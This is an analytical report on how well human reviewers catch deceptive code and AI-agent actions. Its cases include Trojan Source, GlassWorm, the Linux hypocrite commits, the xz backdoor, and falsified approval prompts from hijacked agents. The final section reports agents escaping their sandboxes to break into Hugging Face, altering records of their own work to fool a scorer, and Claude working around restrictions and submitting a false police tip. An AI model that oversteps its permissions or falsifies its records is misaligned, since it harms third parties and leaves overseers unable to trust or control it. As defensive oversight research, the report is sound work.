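Most of what supervisors missed was outside the agent's path. Several looked only at the product Operator had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." People reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made its choices, which left them less attention for the website. But participants nearly always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked them to confirm it, so a well-timed question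 may be more useful than continuous watching.

Watching also fails when the agent works quickly. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), participants paid close attention to an agent on a web page, but many missed brief actions such as adding an item to the cart and couldn't accurately recall what the agent had done. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people reviewed a list of the agent's steps afterwards and still missed errors. The errors were hard to find without detail, but the detailed lists were so long that people felt overwhelmed.

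## Hidden characters and unreadable commands: when the evidence is not on the screen

In most of the experiments so far, the flaw or the dangerous command was on the screen, so a careful enough reviewer could have found it. Sometimes the screen doesn't reveal the problem. Code can contain characters that a screen doesn't show, or shows in a different order from the one the computer follows. An approval prompt can display a command in full while leaving its effect unclear. Some prompts also describe one action while the computer carries out another.

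To catch a deceptive action, a reviewer must have the evidence on the screen, look at it and understand it. Extra care makes no difference if the evidence isn't there. Telling people to look for security problems helped in the code review experiments, but it can't help them see a hidden character.

### Code that reads differently to a person and a computer

Computers store text as a sequence of characters, usually following a standard called Unicode, which covers most of the world's writing systems. Some Unicode characters are invisible and control how the text around them is displayed. For example, Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left, so a sentence that mixes Hebrew and English may need these characters to show its words in the right order.

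*Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, 2021) showed that an attacker could use these markers to make one program look like another. The reviewer reads the code in the order the screen displays it, but the computer follows the order it is stored in. In one example, the code appears to take 50 out of a bank account that holds 100, but the account still holds 100 after the program runs.

The deception worked in all 12 programming languages tested, including Bash, which coding agents use for many of the commands they ask permission to run. A related trick, using look-alike letters from different alphabets, worked in ten of the 12.

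Boucher and Anderson looked for clues that a reviewer might notice. Many editors show comments in a different colour from working code, so a disguised comment may have the wrong colour. The cursor may also jump around when someone moves it along the line. They expected most developers to miss such clues. That seems likely, given how many people miss flaws in plain view, but Boucher and Anderson didn't measure how many reviewers would be fooled.

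### How the software industry responded

On 25 July 2021, Boucher and Anderson began warning 19 companies and organisations responsible for code editors, code-hosting sites and compilers (programs that translate source code into a form the computer can run). They gave the recipients 99 days to prepare before publishing. All 19 confirmed receiving the warning, and nine eventually committed to releasing a fix.

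Some recipients dismissed the report quickly. Boucher and Anderson found that companies tended to close reports immediately if they didn't resemble a well-known vulnerability, such as SQL injection. The developers in the first code review experiment also did much better with the familiar flaw.

When Boucher and Anderson tested popular tools in October 2021, the code-hosting sites GitHub, Bitbucket and GitLab all displayed the deceptive version of the code in Chrome, Firefox and Edge. By the time their paper appeared at a 2023 conference, all three sites had made the reordering markers visible, and GitHub had added a warning banner. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code also showed the markers by default. A few tools, such as the editor Vim, had already displayed the markers as visible codes in the 2021 tests.

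Compiler developers disagreed about whether this was their job. The Rust compiler began to reject code containing the markers, and GCC, a widely used C compiler, began to warn about them. The LLVM project put its check in a separate tool to avoid slowing down its compiler. The Java team said code editors should handle the problem.

To help find out whether anyone had already used the trick, GitHub also searched more than a billion code changes from January to mid-October 2021 for a suspicious pattern of markers and found it in 7,444. Of these, 98.8% were false alarms, such as text in languages written from right to left. The rest included deliberately obscured code that wasn't necessarily malicious, and two cases in which organisations that had received the confidential warning were testing the trick in public.

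Although 98.8% of the search's alarms were false, it flagged fewer than one change in 130,000, so a project that used it to block changes would rarely be interrupted.

### GlassWorm

GlassWorm is a criminal campaign that came to public attention in October 2025. Its operators used invisible characters to store an entire program rather than to reorder visible code. The reader sees what looks like an empty piece of text. When the hidden program runs, it fetches other software that steals passwords and cryptocurrency.

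The fixes after Trojan Source mostly dealt with reordering markers and, in some tools, lookalike letters. GlassWorm used other characters, which were still invisible in code editors in 2025, according to Endor Labs' *How GlassWorm Exploited Unicode Shadows in VS Code Supply Chains*.

Not every attack under the GlassWorm name used hidden characters. Koi Security's *GlassWorm Strikes Again* (2026) divides the campaign into five waves. Most of the waves spread through code editor add-ons, called extensions.

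| Wave | What the attackers used | Invisible characters? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Extensions on Open VSX, a public marketplace | Yes |
| November 2025 | More extensions | Yes |
| November 2025 | Extensions containing compiled programs, also on Microsoft's marketplace | No |
| December 2025 | Extensions for Macs containing encrypted code | No |
| March 2026 | Over 150 GitHub repositories, packages of reusable code and over 72 extensions | In some |

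In the March wave, the invisible characters were in the GitHub repositories (shared project folders), two code packages and at least one extension. A separate report covers most of the 72 extensions, some of which the attackers used to install a second, malicious extension. OpenSourceMalware's *Four arms one monster* links three reports from that week, including one about Python projects taken over through stolen accounts, to the same attackers. In April, SC Media's *Glassworm attackers activate new sleeper extensions on Open VSX* described another group of extensions, which relied on compiled programs, heavily obscured code and additional extensions.

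It's hard to say how many people the campaign affected. The first wave compromised seven extensions on 17 October 2025, with 35,800 downloads according to Truesec's *GlassWorm* (2025) but just over 10,700 according to iTnews' *Hidden "Glassworm" malware spreads through infected VS Code extensions*. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, says in its *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that the higher figure is too high because bots inflated the count. It also disputes the word "worm", because the malware stole credentials that could help the attackers spread it but didn't spread on its own.

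The March count of GitHub repositories is probably too low. Makari (2026), in *Glassworm Is Back*, found at least 151 affected repositories but noted that many others had already been deleted.

### How long it lasted and what found it

Individual attacks were discovered fairly quickly. The Eclipse Foundation considered the first wave contained by 21 October, four days after the extensions were compromised, though Truesec reports that ten extensions were still distributing malware on the second day. In March, the attackers altered the GitHub repositories between the 3rd and the 9th, and security companies published their findings on the 13th and 14th, when the hidden code had been in place for four to 11 days. Koi Security flagged one malicious package on the day it was published.

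These are only the attacks that somebody found, so we can't tell from them how long the average one lasts. The campaign as a whole lasted much longer. Makari's company, Aikido, first found packages that used the technique in March 2025 and published a warning in May, but the technique was still working a year after the first discovery.

CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports that on 26 May 2026 the company, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut off all four channels through which the operators controlled infected computers. By then the attackers had infected hundreds of pieces of open-source software, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain*. But in October, *Pretty Themes, Hidden Loaders* (Boychenko, 2026) described two more malicious extensions in a group linked to GlassWorm, with thousands of installs.

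In the cases that the companies describe in any detail, software made the discovery. Koi Security found the first wave when its automated system detected abnormal behaviour in one extension. An extension's behaviour can reveal that it is malicious even if its code looks innocent. Aikido counted the affected GitHub repositories by searching for a pattern in the code.

That pattern was visible, so human review may not have been hopeless. Makari argues that nobody can rely on visual review to catch what they can't see. This is true of the hidden program, but the program does nothing until ordinary code extracts and runs it. The computer scientist Justin Cappos says in Scientific American's *Open-source software has an invisible vulnerability. Hackers have found it* that this code is typically one line at the bottom. A reviewer who wondered why anyone would run apparently empty text as a program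 would have good reason to refuse the change.

The line was easy to overlook, though, because the attackers surrounded it with small bug fixes and documentation updates that matched each project's style. Koi Security and Makari both suspect that an AI model wrote these surrounding changes, because there were too many projects for people to do it by hand. Makari also mentions that the attackers may instead have reused earlier changes.

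We can't calculate a catch rate from GlassWorm because nobody knows how many people looked at the altered code before it was published. The attackers used stolen credentials to publish some extensions directly, so there may have been no reviewer to deceive. The security companies sell scanners, so they have a reason to emphasise the weakness of human review. But Cappos, an academic, agrees that better tools are the answer and thinks it is shortsighted to blame the projects' maintainers.

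One of the packages from March was a copy of an MCP server, a program that connects an AI agent to an outside service, in this case one that collects web pages. Koi Security points out that such programs run on the user's own computer with access to files and passwords. An approval prompt to install the package could have been accurate and still given no sign of what was hidden inside.

### Commands whose effect can't be read

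A command can be unreadable without containing invisible characters, because it is encoded or is too long and dense for most people to follow. Even a short, clear command can run code that the approval prompt doesn't show. When a user lets an agent run a project's tests, for example, the computer runs whatever is in the test files. Simon Willison's worry about ordinary-looking setup instructions is similar, because the harmful part is in a program that the instructions lead to.

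Encoded commands look strange, and a reviewer who can't read one can refuse it for that reason. This causes some false alarms, since legitimate commands can be obscure too. But a short command that starts a harmful program doesn't look strange, and a reviewer who refused every short command that starts a program would get very little work out of a coding agent.

The 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment doesn't apply when the evidence isn't on the screen. Anthropic described the commands in that experiment as clearly dangerous, so the testers could presumably have recognised the danger by reading them. If the commands were unreadable, people might catch fewer because they can't see the danger, or more because they distrust anything that looks odd.

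The experiment by Hossain and colleagues is somewhat closer, because its harmful requests looked ordinary unless the participant knew what had happened earlier. Showing those earlier events on the screen helped, but the requests were readable and lacked only that context.

Unclear prompts do cause harm outside experiments, as some of the reports of file damage in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* show.

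### Approval prompts that misdescribe the action

Researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 that approval prompts in several coding agents could misstate what would run. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, attributes this to the agent writing the summary that a person approves. If an outsider has hijacked the agent, the summary can be false. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) adds that reordered characters can also lead a person to approve a command other than the one displayed.

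Anthropic and Microsoft didn't treat these reports as urgent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*, the security company Checkmarx demonstrated the problem in Claude Code and Microsoft's Copilot Chat. Anthropic acknowledged the reports in August 2025 and classified them as "informational", a label companies generally use for reports that don't require a fix. Microsoft acknowledged a report that October and later closed it without a fix, saying the behaviour didn't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability.

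That response has some merit, because a false approval prompt can be a late result of prompt injection much earlier in the session, and Checkmarx itself says that no single fix would eliminate the problem. But approval is supposed to protect users from hijacked agents. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists human approval as a defence against prompt injection. If the hijacked agent can also falsify the approval prompt, the user has lost that defence without knowing it.

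Claude Code's automated check is less exposed to this particular trick, because the March 2026 version, at least, didn't see the agent's explanations.

### Flagging, showing and refusing

The most direct defence is to flag unusual characters. In *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible*, Boucher and Anderson (2023) recommend that editors and code-hosting sites mark them with visible symbols or warnings. This makes the evidence visible, but someone still has to notice the warning and understand it. A compiler or build system that rejects code containing these characters doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

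Boucher and Anderson suggest banning only the reordering markers whose effect could spread beyond the comment or piece of text that contains them, because banning every marker, though simplest, would penalise people who write comments in Hebrew or Arabic. GlassWorm's method should be even easier for software to recognise. Koi Security found thousands of invisible characters in what looked like an empty piece of text, and there is no ordinary reason for that.

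Flagging hidden characters won't stop attacks that don't use them. After the first GlassWorm wave, the Eclipse Foundation said it would scan extensions for malicious code when they were published. Some of the malicious extensions in the March wave looked clean at first and added the harmful part in a later update, by requiring a second extension, so someone who had reviewed only the original version wouldn't have seen the harmful part.

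The obvious way to improve approval prompts is to show what will actually happen. Weng proposes that the action a person approves must be the action that runs, and has built a prototype, described as a proof of concept. This would deal with false summaries, but an exact command can still be hard to interpret, so the prompt should also state the consequence in a sentence, as the best-performing display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues did. That sentence has to come from software the agent doesn't control, because otherwise the agent could falsify it too.

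When the software can't show an action faithfully, perhaps because the command is too long for the prompt or contains characters the screen won't display, it should refuse the action without asking anyone. Checkmarx recommends part of this, such as limiting the length of prompts and removing formatting that could change how they look. It also recommends training users to be more sceptical, which might help with a prompt that looks slightly wrong but not with one that looks perfect.

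These refusals would cause some false alarms. But a program hidden in blank space is strong evidence of deliberate deception, whereas an SQL injection flaw can be an honest mistake. If a scan finds a hidden program in an agent's code, the user should stop the agent and check its earlier work too.

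## Malicious contributions to real software projects

In August 2020, two researchers at the University of Minnesota sent three deliberately flawed changes to the developers of Linux. Reviewers accepted none of them, but noticed the planted flaw in only one. The sample is tiny, but these reviewers were working on a real project and didn't know they were being tested. In most of the better-known attacks, the attacker could change the code without anyone's approval, so those attacks can't show how well reviewers detect deception.

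### Three flawed patches for Linux

Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu wanted to know whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, through small changes that looked helpful. Kernel developers email proposed changes, called patches, to the maintainers, who decide what goes into each part of the kernel. Wu and Lu called their patches "hypocrite commits" because each seemed to fix a minor problem but would create a worse one.

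They used two anonymous email accounts, under the names George Acosta and James Bond. The University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021) reproduces the patches and the replies. The accounts sent five patches, but one was a genuine fix from another project that went out from the wrong account. These are the other four:

| Patch | Maintainers' response | Noticed the planted flaw? | Result |
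|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed fix for a memory leak | Recognised it as a repeat of a bad change from 2019 | Yes | Rejected |
| Supposed fix in one device driver | Pointed out a different bug and untidy code | No | Researchers sent no new version |
| Supposed fix in another driver | Suggested moving the new lines | No | Researchers withdrew it |
| Extra error message | Accepted it | There was no flaw | Became part of the kernel |

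Reviewers clearly caught a malicious patch only once, and that depended on a maintainer's memory. Another developer, presumably honest, had sent almost the same patch in 2019. Maintainers missed its security flaw and accepted it, then removed it when they learned of the flaw. A maintainer remembered this and rejected the new patch within hours.

The maintainers who reviewed the two driver patches asked for changes without mentioning the planted flaws. Those changes would probably have removed the flaw from one patch by accident, but may well have left it in the other. In the Solana experiment, too, most of the refusals came from people who hadn't found the vulnerability.

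When Wu and Lu sent the fourth patch, they believed that it was flawed too. After the maintainer accepted it, "George Acosta" asked whether two of its lines were in the wrong order, and the maintainer replied that the order didn't matter. Wu and Lu later concluded that the patch was harmless.

### How much credit the reviewers deserve

Reviewers accepted none of the three deliberately bad patches, but people disagree about what that proves. Sharma reports in *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board investigated and concluded that developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch and that review had worked as intended. Derek Jones, who writes about software research, also considers all three to have been spotted.

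The programme committee of IEEE S&P (2021), the conference that had accepted Wu and Lu's paper, said more cautiously that developers rejected the patches for reasons "not necessarily related to the bugs themselves". The emails support the committee's account.

Quite poor reviewing could also have produced this result. Reviewers who accepted half of all such patches would still reject three in a row about one time in eight.

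Wu and Lu (2020), in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)*, said they had pointed out the bug as soon as a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, and that in all three cases the maintainer had agreed not to go ahead. But in the emails they published four months later, no maintainer approved a flawed patch. The only patch that looked good to a maintainer was the harmless one, but their paper included it among its three examples. IEEE S&P called the paper's description ambiguous and in some cases misleading.

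### What the audit found

In April 2021, the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman saw another batch of poor patches from the university and assumed the experiment had resumed. He banned the university from contributing, and the advisory board organised a review of its earlier work. A reader commenting on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) noted that the board's report thanks 85 developers for helping.

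Reviewers checked 435 changes that had already been accepted into the Linux kernel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 349 were correct, 39 were wrong and still needed fixing, and developers had already fixed another 25. Most of the remaining 22 no longer mattered or were made before the research group existed.

The university says that its staff and students sent all of these in good faith. If so, at least 64 honest mistakes, or 15% of the changes, got past reviewers, which is better evidence of what reviewers miss than the three planted patches are. The 15% isn't the share of faulty patches that reviewers miss, because the audit left out the faulty patches they had rejected. The mistakes also weren't necessarily security flaws.

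Kroah-Hartman's suspicion seems to have been a false alarm. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) described the April patches as superfluous and poor, but honest. When a developer complained that maintainers had accused people of malice without cause, board member Kees Cook (2021) agreed that the announcement should have separated intentional flaws from unintentional ones. Reviewers had missed two deliberate flaws when they suspected nothing, then mistook ordinary bad work for an attack once they were suspicious.

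### Why people condemned the study

Wu and Lu experimented on the maintainers without their consent. In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the research group explained that maintainers who had given permission "would be on the lookout" for the patches. The university's ethics board ruled that the experiment wasn't research on human subjects, but only after it was over. IEEE S&P later found that the board hadn't received enough detail about the experiment.

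IEEE S&P also criticised the deception, the failure to tell the maintainers afterwards, and the risk of accidentally putting bugs into critical software. It admitted that it had overlooked an ethical concern raised by one of its own reviewers. In its view, a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative and much less risky.

One reader on LWN was less critical, comparing the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to test their staff. Another replied that managers authorise those tests and that staff have usually agreed to the terms.

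Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper in April, writing that they should have asked the community's leaders to approve the work first. Asking for approval needn't have ruined the experiment. If the leaders had kept the details to themselves, reviewers still wouldn't have known which patches were fake.

### xz Utils: a helpful contributor

xz Utils is a free program for compressing files. On Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora, three widely used versions of Linux, the software that handles remote logins also used part of it. In early 2024, someone calling themself Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor, which would have let the attacker run commands on another person's computer without logging in.

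The xz attacker spent more than two years preparing. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless patch in October 2021. More patches followed, and Cox considers them fine even in retrospect.

Lasse Collin had maintained the project since its early days and was working on it alone. In April 2022, a stranger began to complain on the project's mailing list about delays in handling Jia Tan's patches, and a second soon joined in. Collin explained that long-term mental health issues had slowed the work and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". The second stranger replied that Collin should know his own limits and suggested handing part of the project to someone else. Neither stranger's email address had appeared anywhere else online, so Cox thinks the strangers were probably fake identities meant to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

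By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly. According to The Intercept (2024), Jia Tan's changes no longer needed anyone's approval because Jia Tan was a co-maintainer. Collin had approved Jia Tan as a contributor rather than each later change, and the evidence for doing so was good at the time.

Large projects depend on this sort of trust. In August 2020, Wu wrote to the kernel developers about malicious contributors, without mentioning the patches. Kroah-Hartman replied that they accept work from trusted colleagues: "we don't review their contributions because we trust that they did". Kroah-Hartman added that trusting people means expecting them to fix their errors, not to avoid making any. That is a sensible way to deal with mistakes, but it fails if the error is deliberate.

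### What a reviewer of xz could have seen

The backdoor and the changes around it arrived separately, and some were much easier to see than others.

| Part | Who let it in | What a reader could see |
|---|---|---|
| A speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on (June 2023) | Collin and Jia Tan | A plausible change, harmless on its own |
| Test files with a program hidden inside (February 2024) | Jia Tan | Data that no person can read |
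| The script that activated the hidden program (February 2024) | Jia Tan | Nothing in the shared code, because it was only in the release files |
| A typo that switched off a security feature (February 2024) | Apparently Collin | A small mistake in readable code |

Reading the code in the xz repository closely would not have revealed the backdoor, because the script that activated it was only in the release. The new test files in the repository offered at most a hint. The project already had many unreadable test files for good reasons, but Freund (2024) noted in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that none of the project's tests used the new ones. Someone who compared the release with the repository would have found the altered script, although releases normally contain some extra files of that type.

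Nobody had to approve the hidden program or the script. Collin writes in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed both affected releases.

The typo is the best evidence that a reviewer missed something. The records list Collin as the person who added it to the project. Jia Tan could have forged that entry, but Cox thinks Collin more likely overlooked the mistake. Collin later checked the project's changes one by one and, according to the Tukaani website, found no sign of such forgery. We don't know how closely Collin had read the change, which came from someone who had been a trusted partner for over a year.

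People at Debian and Fedora also accepted the new release. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer to promote it, and an account that had supplied the 2023 speed improvement asked Debian to adopt the second affected version. Debian did so two days later. But they were accepting an update from an established project, and there is no record that anyone there read the malicious parts and approved them.

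### Half a second

In early March 2024, software tests on Red Hat's versions of Linux began to show errors in the part of xz that contained the backdoor. Jia Tan published a fix that Cox calls a misdirection, and the next day replaced the hidden files with ones that avoided the errors.

Andres Freund, an engineer, had noticed some of the same errors and that remote logins were using too much processing power. On Freund's computer, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version and 0.3 seconds without it. When Freund investigated, he at first suspected that only Debian's copy was affected. He published the discovery on 29 March, five weeks after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux.

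Freund wrote that they were not a security researcher. They had not been reviewing xz's code and might not have noticed a faster backdoor.

### GitHub in October and November 2026

Recent attacks on GitHub have affected far more projects than the Linux study or the xz backdoor did, but they provide almost no useful evidence about reviewers.

On 8 October 2026, two accounts added a password-stealing file to hundreds of projects, and security researchers found the file in tens of thousands, as Poireault (2026) reports in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*. The attack was a new variant of a campaign called GhostAction. The file had the name of a security check, which might have reassured anyone who saw it later. But both accounts already had permission to change the projects, so the attackers didn't need to persuade a reviewer. The attackers had presumably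 stolen one of the accounts, since it belonged to the original author of an Uber project. They also altered projects inactive for a decade, which suggests that they automated the work.

GhostAction's operators also sent phishing emails disguised as GitHub security alerts. According to The Hacker News' *GhostAction Attackers Plant Credential Stealer Disguised as Font in 94 GitHub Repositories* (2026), the fake login page stole the maintainer's password and then automatically approved the attackers' request for access to the maintainer's projects. GitHub therefore received an approval that the maintainer had not knowingly given. This part of the campaign deceived maintainers about a security alert and a login page rather than about code.

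A second campaign, PolinRider, has links to North Korea. Its operators have altered more than 7,600 projects, partly by hijacking maintainers' accounts and stealing access tokens from developers' computers. *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (2026) describes one method that did need a person's agreement, in which fake recruiters sent job applicants a malicious project to run as a skills test. These applicants weren't reviewing a change to a project they maintained, and nobody has reported how many refused.

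None of these accounts describes a reviewer who read the malicious code and accepted it, and neither do the accounts of the parts of GlassWorm that relied on stolen credentials.

### Why known attacks give no miss rate

We usually know that a reviewer approved a malicious contribution only because somebody discovered the attack later. A miss rate also has to include the attacks that nobody has discovered.

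The number of publicly known attacks is not enough to calculate how often reviewers miss malicious changes. Suppose people submitted 100 malicious changes in one year, and ten became public after reviewers had accepted them. If reviewers rejected the other 90, their miss rate was 10%. If they rejected only ten and accepted 80 others that are still undiscovered, their miss rate was 90%.

Two LWN readers drew opposite conclusions from this. One argued that if a bad actor had sent the Minnesota patches and never confessed, probably nobody would have spotted them. The other said that maintainers would have banned an ordinary person who sent such patches, and it wouldn't have made the news. Both are plausible, and news reports can't show which is right because they don't cover quiet refusals or undiscovered attacks.

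The Minnesota study is small, but it avoids this problem because the researchers disclosed every flawed patch they sent, including those whose flaws no reviewer noticed.

Known attacks are also a biased sample of all attacks, since attacks that slow a computer down or cause errors are more likely to be noticed. In 2021, Jia Tan's account changed another project, libarchive, by replacing some code with a less secure version. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* quotes a description of the change as suspicious in retrospect but unnoticed at the time. The weakening may have been deliberate, and it might have gone unnoticed for much longer if the same account hadn't later made logins half a second slower.

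## How people found out about agents' unsanctioned actions in 2026

People discovered the xz backdoor because it slowed down logins, not because a reviewer objected to it. People also found out late, and partly by accident, about several things AI agents did in 2026. OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic took more than two months to notice that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

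The published accounts don't mention anyone at either company having to approve these actions. The incidents therefore show how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed when it doesn't need approval, but not how well people judge its requests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes meant to isolate them from each other and the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

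Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

The discussions took place on a message board the agents had improvised inside a service for installing software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used exposed passwords and previously unknown software flaws to get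 into Hugging Face's servers, where they copied some private data and code.

The agents mainly seem to have wanted a passing score. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they got it. They hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This interest was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

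The agents had also misunderstood the scorer. OpenAI's version of it didn't check how they got the answer, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, but none told a person. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

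### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of this behaviour well before the attack. These dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the board was |
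| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | Staff traced this to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It shut the intruder out without knowing whose agents were responsible |
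| 19–20 July | Another security alert led OpenAI to investigate | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the break-in |

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these passwords because of the intrusion.

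The decision on 27 June is the closest anyone at OpenAI came to approving the agents' behaviour. The staff on call investigated the evidence and correctly identified where it came from. They may have thought that scanning a network was normal in a hacking test, which would have been understandable because the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away. The decision still shows that people can let harmful activity continue after seeing part of it, even when nobody has disguised it. OpenAI now says that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response.

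It also now requires on-call staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This seems sensible, because a reviewer who doesn't understand what an agent is doing no longer lets it continue by default. The rule would have helped in June only if someone had classed that alert as severe.

OpenAI says software that monitors agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the software wasn't running on these tests. The company also tried its automated check, the one Trębacz and colleagues describe, on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Both results are plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans. But OpenAI was testing its own products after the fact and had used hindsight to improve the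 monitoring for its investigation. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how well the safeguards worked.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the attack using a system in which AI models sort through security data for signs of trouble. The attack took place mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

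Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. One person approving the agents' actions one at a time, at ten seconds per event, would have needed about 47 hours, roughly as long as the attack lasted. Requiring approval might still have helped by forcing the agents to wait, even if the reviewer had judged the requests badly.

### Whom the agents tried to deceive

The agents clearly tried to deceive software. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, and many aimed to alter the records of their own work so that the scorer would count the task as properly solved. METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts, including some that showed a different command from the one that had run.

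All the falsified records that METR found were small, obvious tests. In the reasoning it saw about altering records, agents always targeted the scorer, never a person. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent did, and METR couldn't rule out more skilful tampering that left no trace.

There is less evidence that the agents tried to deceive people. A few wrote harmless-sounding descriptions for malicious submissions to Hugging Face. One chose a particular stolen account to request access to a dataset because the account looked more established and so seemed more likely to be granted access.

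Other agents gained access to restricted datasets by asking for it. METR doesn't say whether a person or a computer granted these requests. If a person did, this is the only part of the incident in which somebody approved an agent's request, probably believing it came from the account's real owner. METR reports only that "a few" requests succeeded and others went unanswered, which isn't enough to calculate a catch rate.

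Some of the agents also asked each other for approval, and accepted answers from agents that had no authority to give them. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent wrote "GO". In another case, an agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner, and another agent said no because that would be manipulative.

METR's conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people also depends partly on an AI's reading of the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, read them and report what it found. The model gave one of the submissions a harmless-sounding label and didn't make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no sign that the omission was deliberate, but it wasn't confident that it would have noticed the model lying.

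### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that some of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. A larger search followed, and according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four cases came from tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

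The accounts don't mention a person approving any of these actions. Anthropic says Claude never tried to conceal evidence of what it had done, but nobody had looked at that evidence. People couldn't have read all 481 million transcripts, since one person reading a transcript a minute without a break would need more than 900 years.

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and on its own web access. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, but its report withholds the organisations' names and many of the details that outsiders would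 need to judge this.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This isn't evidence of an intent to deceive, but it is still a problem for human approval, because an agent that works around other restrictions may also work around an approval step.

In one case, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Fortune doesn't explain how Anthropic set this limit. If it was only an instruction, it depended on the model following it, unlike Claude Code's permission rules, which apply whether or not the model follows instructions.

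### A false tip to the police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the site's form as though it might have information about a case, and submitted it.

The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune reports that they then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Fortune doesn't say whether a person or a spam filter marked it.

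Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip. According to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026), the company didn't discover it for more than two months, which would leave less than three weeks before it told the police. Anthropic had been searching its records since July, so even a company that is looking for unintended actions can take months to find one. We only know the delay for incidents that somebody eventually found.

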